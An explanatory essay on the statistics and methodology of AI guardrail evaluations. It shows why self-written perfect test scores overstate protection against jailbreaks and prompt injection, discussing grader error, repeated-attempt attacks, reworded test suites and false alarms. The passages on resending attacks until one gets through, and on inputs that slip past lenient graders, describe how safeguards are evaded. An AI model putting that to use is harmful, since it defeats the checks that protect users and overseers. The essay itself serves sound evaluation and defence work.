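# Perfect scores on self-written tests in AI safety claims

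## What a score of 700 out of 700 says

Developers of AI products often publish test results in which a safeguard stopped every attack. In many of these tests, the people who built the safeguard also wrote the attacks. The results appear in product announcements, code repositories and sales pages as a fraction such as 10/10 or a "100% block rate", and buyers or regulators have to decide how much weight to give them. That decision matters more now that many AI systems are agents that read email, run code and spend money for their users.

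A bakery's website can illustrate the terms. Its AI assistant answers customers, reads suppliers' emails and orders flour. The assistant's developer has instructed it never to give out the recipe for the house cake.

A *guardrail* is a component that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions, and blocks any it classifies as harmful. At the bakery, it would block a reply that contained the recipe. Some guardrails match text against fixed rules, and others are AI models themselves. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that both types make two kinds of error. Blocking a customer who only asked whether the cake contains nuts would be a false positive, and letting the recipe out would be a false negative.

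A *jailbreak* is an input a user writes to get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse, as when a customer coaxes the recipe out of the assistant. *Prompt injection* means instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, written to make it act against its user. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line telling the assistant to order five hundred extra sacks of flour. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the term in much the same way, but Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* also applies it when a user subverts an application that a developer has set up for a particular job, so the recipe example would count as well.

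The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. If three of twenty attempts on the recipe work, the rate is 15%, and the remaining 85% is the block rate. The *grader* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt worked, for example whether a reply that lists the ingredients without the quantities counts as giving the recipe away. A *threat model* describes who attacks, and with what knowledge, access, effort and aim. A rival baker with a private copy of the guardrail and a free month belongs in a different threat model from a curious customer with five minutes.

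### How the number came about

In a hypothetical case, a small vendor sells a guardrail for assistants like the bakery's. Its engineers pick seven harms, write ten attacks for each, and reword each of the 70 attacks ten ways. The result is a test suite, a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for marking each as passed or failed. The guardrail blocks every attack, and the vendor truthfully advertises "700/700 blocked". But the vendor made half a dozen choices in producing that score, and changing any one of them could have given the same product a different score.

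The score depends first on the choice of harms. An eighth harm that the guardrail has no rule for would have added a hundred inputs, and if all of them had got through, the score would have been 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. Prediction Guard, a company that sells safeguards for AI agents, tested its own product against ten categories of risk and reported that it blocked every attack in five of them. A less candid firm could have tested only those five and reported a perfect score.

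Whether each prompt is actually harmful also needs checking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had used to compare language models. Ten of the prompts supposedly broke OpenAI's rule on political activities, but the paper found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. In a guardrail test, a product would have earned two points for blocking those two requests, which customers would expect it to allow.

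The vendor's engineers wrote both the guardrail and the attacks, so the test probably omits attacks they didn't think of when they built the guardrail. The 700 attacks are also rewordings of only 70 ideas, and the vendor could just as truthfully have advertised 70 out of 70, which looks much less impressive. Large companies' results also vary with the source of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on prompt injections that OpenAI already knew about, aimed at the model's links to outside services, according to the security company NeuralTrust. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that attacks on the same model succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in OpenAI's other tests with instructions hidden in material the model reads. At that rate, about 26 of 700 attacks would succeed.

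A test written by an outsider can still be easy. The developer of TealTiger, an open-source guardrail, tested it on 27 attacks from someone else's collection and reported that it caught them all (Chilakamarti, *TealTiger vs AIGoat*). The same developer also tested it with Garak, a tool from Nvidia, and reported the result in *We Published Our AI Guardrail's 37% Detection Rate. Here's What We Learned*. The two runs may have differed in version and settings as well as in attacks, so the gap between 100% and 37% has more than one possible cause. According to Schulhoff, guardrails get flattering results of this sort because testers usually give them a fixed set of prompts designed to beat a different system.

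A guardrail's settings can move its score from one end of the scale to the other. The guardrails alone accounted for about 53% of TealTiger's 27 catches; the rest depended on an additional layer of policies. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers a toolkit for controlling AI agents, warns that the software allows every action when no policies are loaded. It would then score zero on the 700 inputs. VentureBeat cited a similar spread in Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 model. Attackers hijacked its browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.5% with them. When testers kept the safeguards on and switched off the model's reasoning step, the figure fell to zero across all 129 test environments. The invented vendor ran its guardrail at the strictest setting, but a bakery using it might well relax that setting after complaints. A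 guardrail that blocked every message would also score 700 out of 700, so a careful tester includes harmless requests.

Each of the vendor's inputs was tried once. AI models vary their output from run to run, so an attack that fails once can work on a later try. If each of the 700 inputs has a one in a thousand chance of getting through on any single try, one pass through the suite has a roughly even chance of a perfect score. If an attacker can try each input 392 times, the chance that a given input works at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁹², or about 32%, so about 227 of the 700 should succeed. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which one attack method had a single attempt per goal and the other had the best of 392. An earlier study had put 160 undisguised requests to Meta's Llama 2 once each and counted 31% as successes. When Chouldechova's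 team repeated the same requests 50 times each, with the model set to answer more randomly, at least one reply succeeded for 83% of them.

When each input is run more than once, the tester must also choose how many runs have to be safe for the input to pass. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a testing framework in which a developer can require that an action be safe in at least 80% of runs. That is a reasonable way to test a system whose behavior varies between runs. But if the vendor had run each input ten times under such a rule, it could have reported 700 passes out of 700 even if as many as 1,400 of the 7,000 attempts had got through.

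The grader in the invented case is a short script that looks for an apology in the assistant's reply and, if it finds one, records a block. If 14 replies apologised and then gave the recipe anyway, the script would record 14 blocks, and a product with a true block rate of 98% would advertise 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues put the general relation in a formula. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of real blocks that it mistakes for successes. The rate a tester should expect to measure is

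tα + f(1 − α).

In one worked example, two systems are equally weak, with α at 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Its grades still put α at 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes a different mix of mistakes on each. Graders also need a rule for which part of a system gets credit for a block. If the guardrail stops 640 inputs and the model behind it declines the other 60, the pair has blocked 700 but the guardrail has blocked only 640.

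Finally, the advertised score came from a later run. In the first run, 45 inputs got past the guardrail, and it scored 655 out of 700, or 93.6%. The engineers adjusted the guardrail until it caught those 45, then ran the suite again. They could also have removed the 45 from the suite as unrealistic and announced 655 out of 655. TealTiger's developer was open about this stage. After the 37% result, he sorted the 44 missed attacks into types and set a target of more than 80% for the next version. This is sensible, but a new score on the same attacks would measure how well he had fixed those misses. Only the 37% result dates from before he studied them.

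### Three claims in one fraction

A reader can take "700/700 blocked" as any of three kinds of claim, named here as in Chouldechova and colleagues. As a *descriptive* claim, it means the guardrail blocked these 700 inputs, in this version and under this grader. As an *inferential* claim, it means the guardrail blocks attacks of these kinds, including ones nobody has tried yet. As an *evaluative* claim, it means the product is safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Nobody disputes the percentages for the patients in the trial, but expecting the same for future patients requires a statistical inference, and calling the new treatment better requires a judgement about side effects and perhaps cost.

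An honest log is enough to settle the descriptive claim. The inferential claim needs a defined population of attacks that the tested ones can represent. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that the tester specify this population in a threat model that states what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and under what conditions they work. The measured rate then estimates how likely an attack from that population is to succeed. The vendor's 70 attacks sample only what its engineers thought of, and a confidence bound on the result would be meaningless without a defined population.

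The evaluative claim can be false even when the inference is sound. A guardrail might stop every attack of the seven kinds and still turn away a third of the bakery's customers, or do nothing to prevent the eighth harm. Most advertisements make only the descriptive claim and leave the reader to infer the evaluative one.

### Two published perfect scores

The invented vendor has real counterparts. Lourens Wasserman's *10 AI Attacks. 10 Blocked. 0 Lines of Code Written* reports a demonstration of Neurop Forge, a tool that confines an AI agent to a list of approved operations, five in this case. Each of the ten attacks asked for an operation that wasn't on the list, such as deleting a database, and the log gives the same reason for all ten refusals. The scoreboard reads "PERFECT SCORE: ALL ATTACKS BLOCKED", and the post announces, "This is what AI governance looks like." A short list of permitted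 operations is a respectable security measure, and the demonstration confirms that the tool checks requests against it. But no attack tried to do harm with one of the five approved operations, so the result was settled once Wasserman had drawn up the list.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, is more serious work. It checks every action an agent proposes against written policy. The project's front page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, reports a violation rate of 26.67% for agents that are only instructed to behave and "0.00%" with the toolkit. Microsoft's *Benchmark* documentation describes a test with the same figures. The project supplied the 60 prompts, 45 of which asked for prohibited actions. The toolkit stopped all 45, as the stated hypothesis predicted, and let through all 15 legitimate requests. Anyone can download the prompts and rerun the test.

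The published comparison figure, 26.67%, is less reliable. According to the documentation, the baseline "simulates" a language model with a safety prompt, and its average response time was 0.02 milliseconds, far faster than a language model can answer. If the figure came from that simulation, it reflects the project's assumptions about how often models disobey. Microsoft nonetheless presented it to developers as the result of relying on a model to follow rules. In the same announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that the toolkit judges actions one at a time and does not yet detect a harmful sequence of individually permitted ones. For example, an agent with permission to read a customer list and post messages could publish the list.

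Others read the zero more generously. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* says the result "should end the argument" over whether such enforcement is worth the engineering effort, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 45 prompts. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review, calls the architecture sound on paper but notes that outside testers have since published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit.

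### Why builders write their own tests

Self-written tests are still useful. The builder knows what the product is for and which tools it can reach, and can write a test the day a new tool is added, months before any outsider sees it. Writing tests also settles arguments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that early tests make a team specify what success means for its agent, and that tests later help keep quality steady.

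Self-written tests are most useful for catching regressions, which are old faults that return after a change. An engineer who tightens one rule can loosen another without noticing, and a new version of the underlying model can undo a repair that nobody has touched. Microsoft built RAMPART largely to catch such faults. When a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) finds a weakness, an engineer turns the finding into a test that runs again on every later change. Anthropic gives the same advice in a course for failures in live use, where the team that owned the incident writes a test that stays in the suite permanently.

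A perfect score is routine in a suite of this kind. Tessl, in notes on Anthropic's guidance, gives the target for regression tests as close to 100%, whereas tests of new capabilities should start with low scores and leave room for improvement. The invented vendor's 700 inputs would make a good regression suite. Its engineers would learn little from a score of 700 out of 700, but a great deal if the score fell to 698 after an update.

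## What zero failures can prove statistically

The bakery wants to know how often the guardrail will let through an attack that nobody has sent yet. Elementary statistics gives an answer if the 700 inputs are independent, the vendor drew them at random from the attacks the bakery will face, and the grader made no mistakes. None of these conditions holds for the invented vendor, but the calculation is still worth doing because it shows the most that a perfect score could prove.

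### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one attack gets through. The guardrail then blocks a single attack with probability 1 − p, and 700 independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)⁷⁰⁰. If p were 1%, that probability would be about 0.09%, so the buyer could rule out a failure rate that high. If p were 0.1%, it would be the roughly even chance mentioned earlier, and a perfect score would be no surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and look for the failure rate at which only one test in twenty would come out perfect:

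(1 − p)⁷⁰⁰ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives 700 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/700, or 0.43%. For n attacks, p is about 3/n, which is why this is called the "rule of three". Drug researchers use it when none of the n patients in a trial had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

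The 0.43% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. The 95% describes the method and means that, if the true rate were above 0.43%, fewer than one such test in twenty would give a perfect score. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.43%, although people commonly read confidence intervals that way, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

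The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes, including 10, the number of attacks in the Neurop Forge demonstration, and 45, the number of prohibited requests in Microsoft's benchmark. The shortcut 3/n is too high for fewer than about 30 attacks, so the table uses the exact equation.

| Attacks, all blocked | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a perfect score if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a perfect score if the true rate is 0.1% |
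|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 64% | 96% |
| 70 | 4.2% | 49% | 93% |
| 700 | 0.43% | 0.09% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | practically zero | 0.005% |

The usual method of calculating error bars fails when the score is perfect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error beside every score. For pass-or-fail items, the formula is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share passed. When s is 100%, the standard error is zero, so the vendor could apply the formula correctly and report "100% ± 0". Bowyer and colleagues show the same problem on a real benchmark of 20 questions. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method that keeps a sensible width at 0% and 100%. For a perfect score, the Wilson upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.84/n, or 0.55% for the vendor. This is higher than 3/n because the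 method divides its 5% allowance for error between the two ends of the interval.

How much a limit like this should change a buyer's confidence depends on how rare the failures are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends clean results against critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless by comparing how probable the result is under two failure rates. A perfect score on 700 independent attacks is about 34 times as probable if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.4 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the buyer learns almost nothing about which of those two rates is right.

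Kaur calculates that if a product fails once in 10,000 attacks, a tester would need about 30,000 prompts to keep the chance of an undeserved perfect score below 5%. The largest of the eight test suites she examined had 2,100 prompts. So a perfect score can be good evidence against common failures but provide little evidence about rare ones, which is a problem where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

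### Reworded attacks

The vendor's 700 inputs are 70 attacks, each reworded ten times. A guardrail that blocks one wording of an attack will probably block the other nine. In the extreme case, all ten wordings always give the same result, so the test amounts to 70 trials and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.43% to about 4.2%, or one attack in 24.

The truth usually lies between 70 and 700. Survey statisticians estimate where with a correction called the design effect, which Kaur applies to AI tests:

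1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. With ten wordings and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, the 700 inputs are equivalent to about 368 independent ones, and the limit is 0.8%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and prefers a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

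The MGSM benchmark is a realistic comparison because it consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in an Anthropic model's results, the standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the naive one. If the vendor's rewordings resembled one another as much as MGSM's translations do, its 700 inputs would count as about 200 independent ones, and the limit would be about 1.5%.

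We can't estimate ρ from the perfect run, because every result in it is the same, but we can from the vendor's first run, in which 45 inputs got through. If those 45 came from five of the ideas, with nine wordings each, then the wording hardly matters and the right count is about 70. If they were scattered across 40 ideas, the wording matters much more and the right count is nearer 700. A vendor that publishes only the second run leaves out this information.

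Running the same input several times creates a similar counting problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce harmful responses, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. The invented vendor could run each input ten times and advertise a score of 7,000 out of 7,000 without adding any new attacks.

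### Repeated attempts

A failure rate of 0.43% is riskier than it sounds to a buyer who imagines one attack. The formula used earlier for 392 tries gives an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries at that rate a nearly 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker would have a 50% chance after about 160 tries. If the true rate were ten times lower, at least one of 1,000 tries would still succeed about 35% of the time.

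This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of failure, but two very different guardrails could have the same average failure rate. One might let through any input 0.43% of the time at random. Another might let through three particular inputs in 700 every time and always block the rest. An attacker can get past the first by resending the same message. Resending a blocked message won't work against the second, but an attacker who tries different messages will find one that always gets through and can keep using it.

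Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method around this variation. They test each harmful request n times, note the share S of requests that have succeeded at least once, and estimate a number α from how the successes are spread over the requests. The forecast share after N tries is

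1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α.

If 20% of requests have succeeded within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 68%. In the experiments, forecasts from 100 tries missed the real figure at 1,000 tries by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attack methods also changed with the number of tries in some cases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test that allows one try per input can therefore mislead a buyer about both the size of the risk and which attack to worry about.

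The method requires some successes. If every attempt has failed, the best-fitting α is zero, and the formula predicts zero successes no matter how many more attempts the attacker makes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, gets around this by measuring how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. A model that refuses a request may still have a small probability of complying, and the researchers estimated that probability for every request in a small test. They then took the ten highest values and extended the trend to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

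A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the vendor can't get even that from a log that records "blocked" 700 times. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt to the defence.

### Where the attacks came from

A pollster can estimate a whole country's opinion from a thousand calls because the people called are chosen at random. Miller applies this idea to AI tests by treating the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of possible ones. That is a reasonable simplification for a school mathematics test, but not for a set of attacks that the vendor's engineers thought of.

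According to Kaur, a clean result limits the failure rate on the kind of input the tester sampled but, without some further assumption, places no limit on the rate anywhere else. Suppose the guardrail fails on every message in Welsh. If none of the 700 inputs is in Welsh, the score is perfect, yet the failure rate for a bakery in Cardiff could be very high. Writing 70,000 more inputs in English would shrink the calculated limit about a hundredfold without lowering the bakery's failure rate.

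Real attackers don't sample at random either. They look for an input that works and keep using it, so a hole that a random draw would hit once in a million times can account for every attack the bakery receives. The 0.43% describes an average over inputs, so it doesn't limit how often such attacks succeed.

Kaur also compared the wording of two well-known collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. She notes that the real messages were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the test prompts are from real attacks. She knows of no large published collection of real attacks, and she would rather see one built than see the existing benchmarks grow.

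In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) does this arithmetic for his own product, a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents. A script filled in templates to produce harmless messages and attacks. The guardrail caught every attack and raised no false alarm on 10,000 harmless messages in any category, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 0.0384% on the false-alarm rate. Because the attack templates used the patterns that the guardrail looks for, Metere calls the result a statement about coverage and "not a generalisation claim". The 0.0384% limit is correct for messages from his templates, but a customer whose staff write differently can't rely on it.

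### False alarms

Attack results alone, however they are analyzed, can't show whether a guardrail blocks every request. Checking for this requires a set of harmless requests, known as a *benign control*.

The full version of Metere's product adds a monitor for unusual behavior, and in the large test it caught every attack. It also blocked 37,787 of the 40,000 harmless messages, including all 10,000 in each of two categories. The test sent about 250 messages a second, and the monitor flags any sender that exceeds 60 a minute. Metere reasonably regards this as correct behavior under an unrealistic load. But if the test had not included harmless messages, the table would have shown a perfect score and no sign of the problem.

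Even a low false alarm rate can be a serious problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the guardrail catches every attack but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. It will block about 100 of the 9,999 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 101 is real. A bakery that receives 200 messages a day would turn away two customers a day to stop one attack every seven weeks. Its owner would soon loosen the settings or stop reading the alerts, and the score of 700 out of 700 would no longer describe the product in use.

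Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the share of intrusions detected, limits the performance of such software.

The rule of three also shows how many harmless requests a test needs. For half of the bakery's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the vendor would need to test about 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. XSTest, a published set built to detect excessive refusals, has 250 safe prompts, so a clean result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 1.2%. In Microsoft's benchmark, all 15 legitimate requests got through, which is compatible with a rate as high as 18%. At the bakery, that rate would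 mean about 1,800 false alarms for each attack. Metere's limit of 0.0384% would mean at most about four, if the bakery's customers wrote like his templates.

### Grader error

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. In a guardrail test, the thoroughness of the search depends on the grader.

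A lenient grader can make the measured attack success rate, tα + f(1 − α), much lower than the true rate α. A perfect score on 700 independent inputs limits the measured rate to 0.43%, so the true rate can be as high as 0.43% divided by t, the share of real successes that the grader recognises. If the grader recognises half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.9%. The script that looked for apologies recognised none of the 14 replies that gave the recipe away, so for replies of that kind t is zero and the score sets no limit on the true rate.

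AI graders can also miss failures. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight AI models grade the same 900 replies to harmful requests as "refuse", "evasive", "comply" or "gibberish". One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled none of them "comply", while Claude Opus 5 gave 179 that label. Llama still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of the replies, because most were plain refusals that any grader could recognise. A vendor could cite that figure accurately as proof that the grader is sound.

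The reference grader counted 128 of the replies as compliant. Another small model, gemma-2-9b, flagged only five of these. If the vendor's grader missed as many, the vendor's limit would rise from 0.43% to about 11%. The reference grader may also have missed compliant replies, since human raters found compliance in 28% of a small weighted sample where it found 15%.

Bin Safi proposes publishing how often the grader used each label, a check that takes no extra work. Readers who see that the grader labelled 180 replies as neither refusal nor compliance know which replies to examine. The headline block rate also depends on which labels count as blocks. With the reference grader's labels, the rate on these 900 replies is 71.6% if only refusals count and 85.8% if everything short of compliance does.

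Graders also mark harmless replies as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters checked 6,642 replies that an automated grader had marked as harmful and judged only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. Other widely used graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. The study did not examine replies that the first grader had marked as safe, so it doesn't show how many successful attacks that grader missed.

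An overly strict grader can't produce a false perfect score, because its mistakes appear as failures. But it can make a vendor's guardrail look more effective than it is in a before-and-after comparison. If the grader overcounts successful attacks on the unprotected model, the guardrail will seem to have stopped attacks that had failed without it.

A grader can also distort a result if it determines which inputs count as attacks. In another test, Metere asked ten language models to write attacks and reported that his guardrail blocked every one that qualified. An attack qualified only if the guardrail blocked it or a separate pattern-matching program recognised it, so the score excluded any attack that both missed. When he added patterns to the guardrail and repeated part of the test, it caught 14.6% more attacks, but the score was 100% both times.

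Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest having people label a sample of replies, measuring the grader's two error rates on it and correcting the score accordingly. If b is the measured block rate and t and f are as before, the corrected rate is

(b + t − 1)/(t − f).

If the score is perfect and the grader never mistakes a block for a success, b is 1 and f is 0, so the formula gives t/t, or 100%, whether t is 0.9 or 0.1. The correction therefore doesn't change the vendor's score, but measuring t still helps set the upper limit. The vendor could give its grader 30 varied replies that contain the recipe. If the grader caught all 30, the rule of three would put t at about 90% or more, and the limit would rise only from 0.43% to about 0.47%. Confidence in that limit would be slightly less than 95% because the calculation now combines two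 uncertain figures.

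## Whether the test could have failed

The upper limits in the previous section don't hold for attacks that the vendor's engineers picked themselves, so the bakery needs another way to judge the score. It can ask how a bad guardrail would have done on the same 700 inputs. If a bad one would also have scored 700, the result is no reason to prefer this product.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws, had there been any. When a method is practically guaranteed to agree with a claim, she calls the agreement "bad evidence, no test". Her article *Severe Testing* (2025) splits the requirement into two conditions. The claim must fit the data, and there must be a high probability that it would have fitted less well if it were false.

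The vendor's score meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on the claim. If the claim is that the guardrail blocks the vendor's 70 attack ideas as worded, the test was severe, because with a sound grader, a guardrail that couldn't do this would have shown failures. The broader claim that the guardrail protects bakeries from attack has hardly been tested, since a guardrail with no defence against an eighth harm, or against any message in Welsh, would also have scored 700.

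Mayo's example is a medical scandal at Duke University, where researchers said they could predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. More than 100 patients joined trials that relied on the method. A student had warned that the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted their model best. When statisticians elsewhere applied the method with the training and test data kept separate, it predicted no better than chance. The hypothetical vendor would make the same mistake if it dropped the 45 inputs that got through, because any guardrail scores 100% on the inputs it has blocked.

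Mayo takes the word "severity" from the philosopher Karl Popper, but she doesn't think a sincere attempt to refute a claim is enough to make a test severe, as some readers of Popper do. The vendor's engineers may have spent a month sincerely trying to defeat their own product, but the bakery needs to know how likely they were to succeed if the product had a weakness.

A claim can also be probable without having passed a severe test. Mayo notes that physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed well before they properly tested for it in about 2012. The bakery might likewise have good reason to trust a guardrail from a firm with a long record, but the 700 inputs would not be part of that reason.

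### The Bayesian version

Bayesian statisticians put the same question as a calculation about belief. Suppose the bakery thinks the guardrail is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong one always gets a perfect score. Let w be the chance that a weak one gets a perfect score too. After seeing 700 out of 700, the bakery should believe that the guardrail is strong with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5w) = 1 / (1 + w).

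If strong guardrails always pass the suite and weak ones pass it 95% of the time, a perfect score raises a reader's belief that the guardrails are strong from 50% to 1/1.95, or about 51%. If weak guardrails pass only 5% of the time, the same advertised score raises that belief from 50% to 1/1.05, or about 95%.

The quantity 1/w is the *likelihood ratio*, or Bayes factor, and it measures how strongly the result favors "strong" over "weak". It is about 1.05 in the first case and 20 in the second. A more sceptical buyer who started at 10% would end at 10.5% in the first case and 69% in the second. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so more inputs help only if they make a weak guardrail less likely to pass.

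Mayo doubts that Bayes factors can substitute for severity, partly because a ratio compares only two hypotheses, and both may be wrong. A single white swan rules out "all swans are black" and so gives infinite relative support to "90% of swans are white", but it is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that 30% are white. A vendor could exploit this by comparing its guardrail with no protection. An unprotected assistant would be nearly certain not to get a perfect score, so the ratio would be very large, but a mediocre guardrail might have scored just as well. The "weak guardrail" in the calculation therefore has to be a product that someone could plausibly sell.

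Her other objection is that the vendor may have selected which result to publish. Suppose the vendor wrote 20 suites, each of which a weak guardrail has a 5% chance of passing, and published the first perfect result. If the suites are independent, a weak guardrail will pass at least one of them about 64% of the time. The Bayes factor for the published suite alone is still 20. A Bayesian who knew about the selection could account for it by setting w at 64%, which gives a belief of 61% instead of 95%. The two schools then agree for the bakery's purposes, provided that w describes the whole procedure behind the advertisement.

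### The argument from Schneier's remark

An old argument from cryptography suggests that w is close to 1 when builders write their own attacks. In a 1998 issue of his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier told amateurs that anyone can "create an algorithm that he himself can't break", and that the hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. In *Schneier's Law*, he traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who complained in 1864 that everyone with a little experience of deciphering was convinced he could build an unbreakable cipher. Schneier's point is that people who fail to break their own cipher treat that failure as a sign that nobody can.

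Applied to a guardrail, the argument has four steps:

1. The builders test the attacks they have thought of.
2. They have already defended against every attack they have thought of.
3. The remaining flaws are therefore ones that no attack in the suite will reach.
4. So the guardrail will get a perfect score whether or not flaws remain.

The first premise holds for the invented vendor, but builders can weaken it by adding attacks from published collections or from real incidents.

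The second premise is false more often than it seems, because an engineer can foresee an attack and still write a faulty rule against it. In the vendor's first run, 45 inputs got through. A self-written suite can therefore be a severe test of whether the engineers implemented their design correctly, even if it is a poor test of whether the design left something out. But after the engineers adjusted the guardrail to catch those 45 inputs, the second premise was true of every attack in the suite. The argument is therefore strongest against the second run, the one the vendor advertised.

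Schneier describes such a repair in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*. A client with no training in cryptography designed his own cipher, and Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the firm broke the new version in two days.

The analogy with ciphers is limited because one practical break usually ruins a cipher, whereas a guardrail that stops most attacks may still be worth buying. Schneier's remark counts heavily against the claim that no attack succeeds, but less against the claim that most attacks fail.

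The step from the first two premises to the third also depends on an unstated assumption that people who overlooked a flaw while building will overlook it again while testing. That is plausible when one engineer does both in the same week. But a vendor could reply that a different engineer or AI model wrote the attacks, so it matters whether builders and testers who work separately tend to miss the same flaws.

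### Shared blind spots

Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each answer. The calculated benefit depended on the programs failing independently, so that two would rarely be wrong on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

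Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide whether radar readings justified launching an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program they had tested heavily.

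Every program had therefore scored 200 out of 200, and 21 of the 27 later failed at least once. Even the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, which is within the 1.5% limit that the rule of three gives for 200 random tests with no failures. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have coincided on about 126. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

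Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The researchers blame gaps in the students' mathematical knowledge for these mistakes, since the specification was clear on both points. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

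The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to others. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study also compared programs with each other, while the vendor's case involves a program and its tests. The lesson still carries over fairly well, because a tester has to think of the case that the builder missed. The students missed the same cases even though they worked separately, which the vendor's engineers did not.

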